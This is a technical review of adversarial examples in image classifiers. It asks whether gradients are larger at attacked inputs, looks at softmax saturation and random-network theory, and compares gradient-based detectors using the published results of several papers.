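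If an attack takes a short step of length s in the direction of the gradient, the gradient norm changes by about sκ, where κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The norm therefore grows where the loss curves upwards and shrinks where it curves downwards. Gradient ascent increases the loss, but it can end on a plateau, where the gradient is small, as easily as on a slope. Neither this reasoning nor the example that follows comes from Finlay and colleagues.

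The cross-entropy loss for the true class does curve upwards, even if the margin is perfectly linear. Suppose that there are two classes and the margin has a slope of 16 everywhere. An attack starts from a clean input with a margin of 6 and continues past the boundary. The margins in this table use the true class as the reference:

| Margin | Loss gradient, true class | Loss gradient, predicted class | Confidence gradient |
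|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| −2 | 14.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| −6 | 16.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For the true-class loss, the hypothesis holds without any special region in the input space. The gradient rises along the path and levels off at 16. The gradient of the predicted-class loss, which a detector has to use instead, rises near the boundary and then returns to its starting value. Finlay and colleagues recognize that the loss is unavailable when the network is in use, so they use the gradient of the model's output instead. Since this output is a set of probabilities, its gradient is again subject to softmax saturation.

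Their own results also suggest that something other than following the gradient makes the images detectable. Their detector flagged 96% of the images produced by PGD and 100% of those produced by the Boundary attack, which computes no gradients. Saturation would explain both results, because every attack in this test perturbed the image until the network misclassified it and so could stop close to the decision boundary.

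*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, were on average about ten times as large at adversarial inputs as at the original ones. The paper attributes this instability to the optimization process that generates adversarial examples, but saturation could also explain it. With two classes and a margin m that is linear in the input, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖². Reducing the margin from 8 to 0.5 multiplies this eigenvalue by about 700, so a tenfold increase doesn't require the adversarial input to be in an unusual region.

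The same paper compares the input gradients for different classes. On natural images, the class with the highest confidence always had the smallest gradient. This was sometimes untrue of adversarial images, more often when the attack had changed the image less. Attacks with small perturbations tend to stop close to the decision boundary, so this pattern also suggests that adversarial inputs have larger gradients because they are near the boundary, not because the attack used gradients.

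Measurements that don't involve the softmax better support the existence of steep regions. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and counted how often neurons switched on or off as the input moved along an ellipse through three training images. Near those images, neurons switched less often and large gradients of the class probabilities were rarer. Softmax saturation could explain the smaller gradients but not the rarer switches, so the network itself is simpler near its training data.

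It is unclear how much this matters for adversarial examples. The ellipse ran through blends of different digits, far from any real image, whereas an adversarial example is usually very close to one. Also, where switches are less dense, the gradient changes less often but could still be large.

### Random networks, where the gradient barely changes

Theory on networks with random weights shows that adversarial examples can exist without the gradient growing between the original input and the adversarial one, so the hypothesis cannot rest on such growth being necessary. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, study networks with independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a single output f, whose sign gives the class. They prove that for any fixed nonzero input, with high probability, a short step along the gradient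 changes the sign of f. Relative to the length of the input, the step shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

The proof has two parts:

- At the input x, the gradient norm is at least some positive constant and the output is at most some constant. A linear function with these properties would change sign within a bounded distance, while the input itself has length √d.
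- Within a ball around x that is large enough to contain this step, the gradient changes by an amount that tends to zero as the layers get wider. Moving x turns some neurons on or off, but in a wide network these are a small share of each layer, and Bartlett and colleagues show layer by layer that their combined effect on the gradient is small.

The network is therefore almost linear between x and the adversarial example, and the gradient is nearly the same at both. The theorem also guarantees that the output at the adversarial example is at least as large in absolute value as at x. If a softmax turned this output into probabilities, the network would be at least as confident in its mistake as in its original answer. The factor p(1 − p) would then be no larger than at x, so the confidence gradient would not rise noticeably either, and a detector could not use either gradient to distinguish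 the two inputs.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that gradient steps also find adversarial examples in random networks with other activation functions. It points out that high-dimensional geometry can explain why most inputs are close to a decision boundary, but not why an attack as simple as following the gradient finds that boundary. Near-linearity explains why the attack works, because the direction of steepest change at the clean input remains a good direction all the way to the boundary.

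Dirksen and colleagues found that in such networks, the largest gradient norm anywhere in the input space exceeds the norm at a single input by only a small logarithmic factor. For the L2 norm, this factor grows like √ln(eL), where L is the number of hidden layers. Apart from a constant, that is 1.8 for 10 layers and 2.4 for 100. They also review proofs that adversarial examples exist, including some for trained networks, and note that the key step in all of them is to show that the gradient is large at the original, unperturbed input.

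These theorems are limited evidence about real classifiers. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires every layer to be wider than roughly the 240th power of the logarithm of the largest width, which no actual network comes near. Their result also fails for very deep networks, which compute an almost constant function when the weights are random. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Roth and colleagues measured nearly constant slopes in trained networks, which suggests that they do, at least along the direction of the attack, but Novak and colleagues show that training changes the network's structure around the data. The random-network results are best taken as a counterexample to the idea that the gradient must be larger at an adversarial input than at the clean one.

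### Predictions for the two kinds of attack

The arguments lead to different expectations for the gradient at the adversarial input, compared with the clean input it came from:

| Argument | Gradient it concerns | Minimum-distance attack | High-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the margin | Margin, somewhere on the line | No prediction for x′ itself | No prediction for x′ itself |
| Softmax saturation | Confidence, or loss for the predicted class | Much larger | About equal, or smaller if the network is more confident than before |
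| Steep regions | Loss, and perhaps the margin | Larger if the attack follows gradients | Larger, possibly more so because the attack goes further |
| Near-linearity, as in random networks | Margin | About equal | About equal |

For minimum-distance attacks, saturation and steep regions would both produce a larger confidence gradient, so a larger gradient doesn't show which is responsible. High-confidence attacks are a better test. If the confidence gradient falls back to the level of clean inputs, saturation is the more likely explanation, and a detector based on that gradient will miss these attacks. If the margin's gradient is also larger deep inside the wrong class, the attack must have reached a region where the network itself is steeper, since the softmax doesn't affect the margin.

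## Is the gradient in fact larger at adversarial inputs?

The gradient is usually larger at adversarial inputs when the attack stops just past the decision boundary, but often not when the attack goes further. However, the published measurements are of several different gradients. The largest reported difference, a factor of up to a thousand, probably comes from a different gradient than the one defined in the paper that reports it.

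### The AdvCheck measurements

The factor of a thousand comes from Chen and colleagues. They computed the layer gradient at one layer of VGG19, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, for clean images and for 500 adversarial examples. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and the pointwise attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it back towards the original. They also added random noise to images and included those that the network then misclassified. To make the two distributions visible on one plot, they multiplied the clean values by 1,000.

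They made similar plots for several layers of AlexNet, also on CIFAR-10, and of ResNet20 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. These plots add DeepFool and JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels at a time. In every case the adversarial values covered a much wider range than the clean ones.

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the stated L∞ budgets were 0.2 for FGSM and 0.3 for BIM and PGD, six to ten times the usual 8/255. At these budgets, PGD could push an image deep into the wrong class, where saturation should make the confidence gradient small again. If PGD did push images that far, the large gradients would be evidence against the saturation argument.

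But the actual perturbations may have been much smaller. Chen and colleagues used the attack library Foolbox, and their PGD settings match the defaults listed in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, which describes 0.3 as the initial limit on perturbation size. By default, Foolbox at that time then searched for a smaller limit at which the attack still succeeded. If Chen and colleagues left this search on, their BIM and PGD examples were close to the decision boundary. The pointwise attack and adding noise until the label changes also end near the boundary by design.

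### A problem with the definition

Chen and colleagues define the layer gradient as the derivative of a logit, before the softmax. For their ResNet20, they usually compute it at the flatten layer, which has 64 units. In a standard ResNet20, this layer feeds the output layer directly. If a is the list of 64 activations, the logit of the predicted class c is

z_c = w_c · a + b_c,

and its derivative with respect to a is w_c. This is a fixed list of 64 weights that doesn't depend on the image. An adversarial image that the network labels a stop sign would have exactly the same layer gradient as a clean photograph of a stop sign. Only 43 different gradients would be possible, one per class, and two sets of images could differ only in how often the network predicts each class. Yet Chen and colleagues report a clear separation for this network too.

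The network's size suggests that it has the standard structure. Chen and colleagues list 276,587 parameters. In the common Keras version of ResNet20, everything before the output layer has 273,792 parameters. Connecting 64 units directly to 43 classes adds 64 × 43 weights and 43 biases, which gives the same total.

The likeliest explanation is that their code differentiated the softmax probability instead of the logit. This is an inference, since the paper says the opposite. It would be an easy mistake to make, because the usual Keras version applies the softmax inside the output layer, so the model's output is already a probability. The derivative is then

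∂p_c/∂a = p_c Σⱼ pⱼ (w_c − wⱼ),

which does depend on the image, through the probabilities. Its norm is at most p_c(1 − p_c) times the largest distance between w_c and another class's weights. As with the confidence gradient, saturation alone could then produce a ratio of about 1,000. Chen and colleagues also made the adversarial examples for their main experiments from training images, on which networks tend to be especially confident.

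If this explanation is right, the ResNet20 result is strong evidence of a difference in confidence but not evidence that the network itself is steeper at adversarial inputs. At earlier layers the logit gradient can vary with the image, so the definition allows a real difference there. Comparing clean and adversarial images that the network classifies with the same confidence could show whether there is one.

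### Weight gradients under six attacks

Dhaliwal and Shintre compared the weight gradient at each altered input with the gradient at the clean input it came from. They used small networks for MNIST, for two CIFAR-10 classes, and for DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that the network sorts into malware and harmless software. The table gives the percentage of altered inputs with the larger gradient of the pair:

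| Attack | MNIST | Two CIFAR-10 classes | DREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 21% | 10% |
| BIM-A (stops at the first error) | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| BIM-B (fixed number of steps) | 64% | 2% | 50% |
| JSMA | 99% | 99% | 40% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 88% | not tested |
| DeepFool | 99% | 100% | not tested |

The two versions of BIM give the clearest comparison because they differ only in when they stop. On the CIFAR-10 classes, the gradient was larger for 93% of inputs with BIM-A but only 2% with BIM-B. Dhaliwal and Shintre attribute this to distance from the decision boundary. Near the boundary, a small change in the weights has a large effect on the loss. BIM-B pushes inputs further away, where the loss is less sensitive.

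The same explanation fits FGSM on these images. Its budget of 0.1 was about three times 8/255, and its single step could not stop at the boundary. All of its altered images fooled the network, but the gradient was smaller at four in five of them than at the original image.

The DREBIN results are harder to explain this way. BIM-A is supposed to stop at the boundary, yet the gradient was larger for fewer than half of its inputs. Each feature of an app is either 0 or 1, so an attack can't change it slightly. BIM-A changed only one feature on average, but even that may have carried some apps well past the boundary. The percentages also seem to include failed attacks, and the DREBIN network still classified half of the FGSM inputs correctly.

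These percentages show how often the gradient grew, but not by how much. They also require comparing each adversarial input with its clean original, which a detector doesn't have. A gradient can be larger than it was at the original and still be well within the normal range for clean inputs.

### The input gradient

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports that the predicted class had the smallest input gradient of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for 99% of clean images, but for only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner examples made from them with κ = 0. Saturation would explain the difference.

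Gaussian noise can also increase the input gradient, as attacks do. On 1,000 clean ImageNet images, the gradient of the loss for the correct class rose steadily as more noise was added.

The paper also reports that raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack made the network more confident in its wrong answers and reduced the gradient for the wrong class. This would be expected from saturation, but the evidence is weak because the paper says the results weren't consistent and describes the gradients at κ = 0 as very low, which doesn't fit the pattern.

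### Curvature along the path of an attack

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, followed the curvature of the loss step by step through PGD attacks. Their measure, relative sharpness, describes how strongly the loss curves when the last layer's weights change. For a single input, it is

‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · Σᵢ aᵢ²,

where w contains the last layer's weights and a the activations that feed into it. The weights are the same for every input, so only the probabilities and the size of the activations can change during an attack. With two classes, the middle term is twice the saturation factor p(1 − p).

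One experiment used ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, within the usual budget of 8/255, to attack a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Sharpness rose quickly, peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss for the true class kept increasing. So PGD with an ordinary budget can end in a region that is very flat by this measure, where the network is confident and wrong.

An earlier version of this work, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in four convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, sharpness began to fall around the third attack step. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already had fairly high sharpness, so the attack ended in a flatter region than it started in. A detector that flagged high sharpness would then rate many adversarial images as safer than clean ones.

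Relative sharpness isn't an input gradient, and activations can affect it without affecting the margin's slope. But saturation should usually make the loss gradient for the predicted class small in the same regions.

Some attacks search for flat regions for reasons unrelated to detectors. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) describes an attack that searches for points where the loss is high and changes little nearby. The resulting examples fooled other networks more often than those from earlier attacks. The paper's plots show a flatter loss surface around these examples than around those from earlier attacks, but they cover only two images.

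### Fisher information

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, used a measure that combines the weight gradients for all possible labels. One version, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, is

Σ_c p_c ‖∇_θ log p_c‖²,

where θ stands for the network's weights. It is the average squared weight gradient of the loss if the label is drawn at random from the network's own probabilities. With two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared norm of the margin's weight gradient, so saturation affects it too.

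They attacked three networks with a ten-step version of FGSM that uses momentum, and compared the trace at altered and original images:

| Images | L∞ budget | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.5% | 52.5% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 79% |
| Fruits-360 | 0.007 | 98.7% | 12.8% | 86% |

On all three datasets, the trace tended to be higher after the attack, but the distributions overlapped. On CIFAR-10, the original image had the higher trace in about a fifth of random pairs of one original and one altered image.

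The 94% on MNIST is the highest result, even though the network still classified over half of the altered images correctly. Martin and Elster counted these failed attacks, so the figure includes images that aren't adversarial examples. A failed attack can still move an image towards the boundary and raise the trace. On CIFAR-10 nearly every attack succeeded, but the budget was less than a quarter of 8/255, so many of the altered images may have stayed closer to the boundary than those in Walter and colleagues' experiments.

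Fisher information can also measure sensitivity to the input instead of the weights, as in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018). A large eigenvalue then marks a direction in which a small change to the image greatly alters the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue has the same formula as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian for a linear margin, so it can increase because confidence is lower, the margin is steeper, or both.

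### Adversarially trained networks and transformers

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that this greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input near the data. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, shows the same effect in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lower curvature means the gradient changes less over a short distance, so adversarial training should make the loss gradients at a clean input and a nearby adversarial one more alike. This evidence is indirect because it comes from curvature, not from comparing the two gradients.

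For *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness in eight adversarially trained versions of a WideResNet, with training budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They attacked each network with 20 PGD steps and a budget of 12/255. In networks trained with small budgets, sharpness still rose and then fell, though it fell later. In those trained with more than 5/255, the adversarial inputs stayed in sharp regions. An attack with 50 steps and a budget of 24/255 reached flat regions in these more robust networks as well.

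Adversarial training can keep an ordinary attack from reaching the flat region deep inside the wrong class. That might make the attack easier to recognize by its gradient. But Walter and colleagues conclude that this training also makes the loss sharper around clean images, which would reduce the contrast between clean and adversarial inputs.

Recent measurements on transformer image classifiers give the gradient's size but don't compare clean inputs with adversarial ones. *DRIFT* (2025) reports the norm of the loss's input gradient for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on a subset of ImageNet with a defence switched on. The median was 1.67, and the middle 90% of values ran from 0.44 to 5.72. Because these values for clean images span a factor of 13, many adversarial inputs could stay within the normal range even if an attack increased the gradient severalfold.

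*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) measured how much the average input gradient varies between batches of CIFAR-10 images. The variation was 0.345 for the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 0.247 for ResNet-18 and 0.268 for DenseNet-121, which are both convolutional networks. A threshold that works for a convolutional network may therefore need adjusting for a transformer.

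The saturation argument applies to any classifier that ends in a softmax, including a transformer. However, Walter and colleagues note that one part of their theory doesn't carry over to transformers. In the convolutional networks they study, all curvature in the hidden layers comes from the output layer, whereas a transformer's attention layers can add their own. Sharpness measured at the last layer is therefore a less complete guide to the rest of a transformer.

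## How do detectors use the gradient, and how well do they do against ordinary attacks?

A gradient-based detector computes one or more gradients at the input, condenses them into a few numbers, and flags the input if those numbers are unlike those from clean inputs. The simplest designs use only the size of a gradient. Others compare the directions of several gradients, which works much better against high-confidence attacks. In the usual test, the attacker has full access to the classifier but doesn't know about the detector. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both at once.

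### A single threshold

The simplest detector comes from Finlay and colleagues. It computes the gradient of every class probability with respect to the image, and flags the image if the largest L2 norm among these gradients is above a threshold. They chose the threshold using only clean images, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, which gave 2.45 for a ResNeXt-34 network on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Flagged | Median L2 size of the change |
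|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | none |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.34 |

If 10 inputs in 1,000 were attacks of these kinds, the detector would catch nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the 990 clean inputs.

This detector may do little more than flag unconfident predictions. Suppose there are two classes and the margin falls from 8 to 0 at a constant rate over a distance of 0.31, a slope of about 26. The slope of the confidence p is p(1 − p) times that, so it exceeds the threshold of 2.45 only when the confidence is below about 89%. An attack that ended at 95% confidence would go undetected. The test doesn't show whether the gradient adds anything to the confidence, because it doesn't compare this detector with one that simply flags low confidence.

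### Weight gradients and a blurred copy

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, use weight gradients and a slightly blurred copy of the image. Their detector has four steps:

1. The classifier predicts a class y for the image.
2. The detector blurs the image and runs the blurred copy through the classifier.
3. It computes the loss of the blurred copy with y as the label, and the gradient of this loss with respect to each layer's weights.
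4. It takes the L1 norm of each layer's gradient and passes these norms to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that y is wrong.

The blur is very light, with a standard deviation of 0.4 pixels, so each blurred pixel still gets about 84% of its value from the same pixel in the original image. It is meant to remove much of an adversarial perturbation while leaving a clean image nearly as recognizable as before. If the network then gives y a lower probability, the loss for y increases, and so does the gradient.

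Blurring the image can undo softmax saturation. An attack that reaches 99.97% confidence in the wrong class shrinks the factor 1 − p in the loss gradient to about 0.0003. If blurring reduces the wrong class's probability to 20%, the factor rises to 0.8, about 2,400 times larger. GraN therefore also tests whether the prediction stays the same after a small change to the image.

Lust and Condurache compared GraN with LID, an earlier detector that measures how an input's activations are spaced relative to those of 100 stored training images. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the AUC in percent:

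| Attack | MNIST: GraN | MNIST: LID | CIFAR-10: GraN | CIFAR-10: LID | SVHN: GraN | SVHN: LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BIM-A | 98.5 | 99.7 | 84.7 | 82.2 | 91.9 | 87.3 |
| BIM-B | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| JSMA | 95.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 97.3 |

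GraN does about as well as LID on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and somewhat worse on MNIST. For the CIFAR-10 network, GraN has 35 parameters, all in the logistic regression, while LID stores 307,266 numbers, nearly all of them pixel values. GraN also took only 0.5% as long to run.

The result for BIM-B is surprising at first, because this attack usually shrank the plain weight gradient in Dhaliwal and Shintre's two-class CIFAR-10 test. Blurring is one possible explanation. Another is that Lust and Condurache trained a separate logistic regression for each attack, so the one for BIM-B could have learned to flag unusually small gradients as a sign of an attack. They say blurring improves the results but isn't essential, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

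On CIFAR-10, both detectors do worst against BIM-A. The closeness of its examples to the decision boundary can't fully explain this, because the Carlini-Wagner attack also tends to stop near the boundary and GraN detects it almost perfectly.

Because GraN saw the same attack in training and testing, these figures don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

### A detector trained on random noise

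AdvCheck doesn't train on any particular attack. Chen and colleagues add random noise to copies of a few clean images until the network misclassifies the copies. They then compute the layer gradient for the originals and the noisy copies, usually at the layer between the convolutional part of the network and its final dense layers, and train a small fully connected network to tell the two groups apart.

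The detector for each CIFAR-10 network was trained on only 10 clean images and 200 noisy ones. The AlexNet detector takes 16,384 gradient values as input and has 512 units in its first layer, so it fits more than eight million weights to 210 examples. This can work only if the two groups are very far apart, as they would be if the gradients really differed by a factor of up to a thousand.

Chen and colleagues tested six classifiers against eight attacks, with 2,000 adversarial examples per attack:

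| Data and network | FGSM | PGD | Boundary attack | Lowest rate for any attack | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| GTSRB, LeNet-5 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 95.6% | 0.7% |
| GTSRB, ResNet20 | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 95.8% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.4% |
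| ImageNet, MobileNetV1 | 96.2% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 92.9% | 5.0% |

Every reported AUC was at least 96.9%. Checking an image for the CIFAR-10 VGG19 took 0.35 seconds on average. A simple image filter took 0.05 seconds, and the slowest competing method, which searches the training set for influential images, took 695 seconds.

The kind of perturbation used in training made little difference. When Chen and colleagues trained the detector on FGSM, the pointwise attack or Gaussian noise instead, it still caught more than 97% of attacks. This would make sense if the detector had learned to recognize inputs near the decision boundary, because adding noise until the label changes also tends to produce such inputs. The detector also caught more than 95% of FGSM examples whichever layer supplied the gradient.

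Several features of the test make these rates hard to generalize:

- **The source images.** All the adversarial examples came from training images, where the network's high confidence makes the contrast with an attacked image larger. If the clean test images also came from the training set, the false positive rates are probably too low as well.
- **The size of the perturbations.** PGD either used its very large stated budget or, if the attack library searched for smaller perturbations, stopped near the boundary. In neither case does the test cover a high-confidence attack with a budget of 8/255.
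- **The strongest attack.** AutoAttack is normally a demanding combination of several attacks. The version here combined FGSM, PGD and a single perturbation applied to all images. It fooled the CIFAR-10 VGG19 on 84.5% of images, whereas PGD alone fooled it on 99.9%.

The results for ResNet20 also add to the doubt about which gradient the detector uses. The logit gradient is the same for every image with the same predicted class, so a detector that received only that gradient could hardly flag every PGD example while flagging fewer than 1% of clean images. If the detector received the gradient of the softmax probability instead, a simple threshold on confidence might have done nearly as well.

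### Why direction can reveal a confident attack

A gradient has a direction as well as a size, and saturation affects the two differently. With two classes, the gradient of the loss for the predicted class is

∇L = −(1 − p)∇m,

where p is the confidence and m the margin. The softmax enters only through the factor 1 − p, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction. A detector that compares directions therefore isn't misled when an attack pushes the confidence close to 100%.

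Dhaliwal and Shintre arrived at this idea from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much the loss on a test input would change if a given training example had more weight. The influence of a training image x* on a test image x′ is

−∇L(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x*),

where the gradients are weight gradients and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The inverse of H is expensive to compute. For 1,000 MNIST training images, multiplying the gradient by it rescaled the gradient by a nearly constant factor and barely changed its direction, so they left it out. Apart from the sign, what remains is a product of three terms:

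‖∇L(x′)‖ · ‖∇L(x*)‖ · cos α,

where α is the angle between the two gradients. For a fixed training image, only the length of the test image's gradient and the cosine can vary.

They then looked for the training image whose gradient was best aligned with the test image's gradient. The cosine between the two gradients was usually close to 1 for clean images, and attacks usually lowered it. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, it fell for 64% of images under BIM-B and 69% under FGSM, the two attacks that seldom increased the gradient's norm. It fell for 79% to 87% of images under the other four attacks, but the norm was a more reliable sign of those attacks. The gradient's direction is therefore a useful signal for high-confidence attacks.

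The detector computes the cosine between the test image's gradient and the gradient of each image in a fixed set of training images, then combines these cosines with a logistic regression. Its AUC was at least 99% for every attack on MNIST, the two CIFAR-10 classes and the Android apps.

Dhaliwal and Shintre also trained the detector on all but one of the attacks and tested it on the remaining one. On the CIFAR-10 classes, its accuracy stayed above 97%. On MNIST, it was 78% for BIM-B and at least 96% for the others. The detector can therefore have trouble with a high-confidence attack such as BIM-B if most of its training examples lie near the decision boundary.

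The last layer's weight gradient is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, multiplied by the activations that feed the layer. With two classes and the same predicted class for both images, that difference cancels out, and the cosine between the two gradients equals the cosine between the two images' activations. In that layer, the detector therefore checks whether the image's features resemble those of training images from the predicted class. This makes it similar to LID and other detectors that compare activations, although the gradients in earlier layers carry further information.

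### Comparing the gradients for different classes

Another design needs no training images at test time. In *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compute the input gradient of the loss once for every possible label. They keep only the sign of each entry, as FGSM does, and compute the cosine between every pair of sign vectors. For ten classes this gives a 10 × 10 table.

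On clean images, the gradients for the classes that the network did not predict mostly point in similar directions, and the gradient for the predicted class points the opposite way. There is a simple reason to expect this. For a label i, the gradient of the loss is

∇Lᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ − ∇zᵢ.

If the network is almost certain of class c, the loss gradient for any other label i is close to ∇(z_c − zᵢ). These gradients all share the term ∇z_c, and a step along any of them favours class c over the corresponding class i. The gradient for label c itself points away from c.

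The same formula applies to an adversarial image that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class, so confidence alone doesn't explain why the gradients would be less aligned for adversarial images. The alignment depends on the logits' gradients. If these are perpendicular, the cosine between two of the differences is 0.5 when the gradients are equally long, and 0.9 when the gradient of the predicted class's logit is three times as long as the others. This calculation is not in the paper, and it leaves out the step that keeps only the signs.

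The detector summarizes the table with ten statistics, five for the cosines between classes that the network did not predict and five for the cosines that involve the predicted class. A standard outlier detector, fitted only to correctly classified training images, then tests whether these ten numbers are unusual.

Schwinn and colleagues tested it on two very different attacks. They ran PGD for 70 steps, which produces confident errors. The Brendel-Bethge attack, a successor to the Boundary attack, produces errors right at the decision boundary. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the L∞ budget was 8/255. They also tested a detector that flags any prediction with low softmax confidence. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector flagged at a false positive rate of 5%:

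| Data | PGD: confidence | PGD: gradient directions | Brendel-Bethge: confidence | Brendel-Bethge: gradient directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 92.6% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 98.5% | 80.7% | 98.1% |
| Fetal heart recordings | 0.5% | 96.7% | 1.5% | 75.9% |

The CIFAR-10 results are the clearest evidence that the gradient's direction contains information that confidence lacks. The confidence detector caught nearly every boundary attack but no PGD examples, because PGD left the network more confident than it is on most clean images. A detector that thresholds the size of the confidence gradient should fail similarly. The direction-based detector caught more than 90% of both kinds, though it did slightly worse on the boundary attack than the confidence detector, which needs no gradients.

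The results also help address whether adversarial inputs lie in unusual regions of the input space. At a confident PGD example, saturation can't explain why the gradients for the classes the network did not predict are poorly aligned, so the network itself must behave differently there. The difference is in the directions of its gradients, which need not be larger.

Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether the gradient for the predicted class would be enough. They made 1,000 noisy copies of an image and measured whether the gradients at those copies pointed away from the original, as they would if the original were at a local minimum of the loss. This partly separated correct from incorrect predictions on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

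Using every class requires one backward pass per class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, using only the five most probable classes gave an average AUC of 97.7%, compared with 98.0% for all 100, over a mixture of attacks and images of unrelated kinds.

### Comparing an image with its neighbours

The detector in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) uses three images: the input, a copy with random changes to at most three pixels, and the most similar image of the predicted class from a reference collection. For each of the four most probable classes, it moves each image by one tiny step of the FGSM attack and records the direction in which the network's features change. It then compares these directions between the three images, and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses the comparisons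 to decide whether the input is adversarial.

Clean images usually respond to a step away from their predicted class in much the same way as their noisy copies and neighbours do, but adversarial images often don't. An attacked image of a dog that the network calls a cat may have features close to those of real cats, but a step away from "cat" tends to move it in a different direction from the real cats.

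On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the AUC was 99.7% for PGD, 99.6% for the Boundary attack and 96.4% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it was at least 99.7% for all five attacks, while two detectors based on distances between activations scored 56% to 82%. Those two had done well on CIFAR-10, so directions may hold up better than distances when there are 1,000 classes.

The detector needs adversarial examples for training, but they can come from a different attack than the one it will face. When trained only on FGSM, it detected PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an AUC of 99.7%. The weakest result was for a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, where the AUC for the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 91.0% to 83.7%. Using four classes instead of only the predicted one raised the AUC for FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 99.8%.

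### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors summarize the network's response in more elaborate ways. Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, measure the intrinsic dimension of a set of weight gradients, roughly the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. They expect this number to be lower for adversarial inputs. To test a single image, the detector adds the image's gradient to a stored set of 50 gradients from natural images and checks whether the estimated dimension changes by an unusual amount. *GradID* reports detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10, including against AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

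The definition is a problem because it computes the loss with the true label, and a deployed detector that had this label could simply compare it with the prediction. Using the true label also makes detection much easier, because the loss gradient then stays large when the model is confidently wrong. If the experiments used true labels, the 92% is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in practice. The definition makes more sense for the paper's other experiment, in which a server checks batches of gradients from several clients who have labelled data, and the detector was more than 95% accurate on SVHN. Razmjoo and colleagues also report that the average gradient norm often failed to separate attacked from clean batches, which would be odd if they had used true labels and the attacks had succeeded.

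In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of a Lipschitz constant to each layer separately. They compare a clean image with an altered version and measure the distance between their activations at every layer. The amplification at a layer is the squared distance after it divided by the squared distance before it, adjusted for the number of activations.

For each layer, researchers estimated an upper limit on how much the layer normally amplifies harmless changes such as crops, flips and random noise. Across 12 combinations of data set and network, 87.5% of attacks exceeded the limit in at least one layer, compared with 3.6% of harmless changes. On average, a single layer accounted for 70% of an attack's total amplification. So attacks seem to gain most of their effect in a few layers rather than growing evenly through the network.

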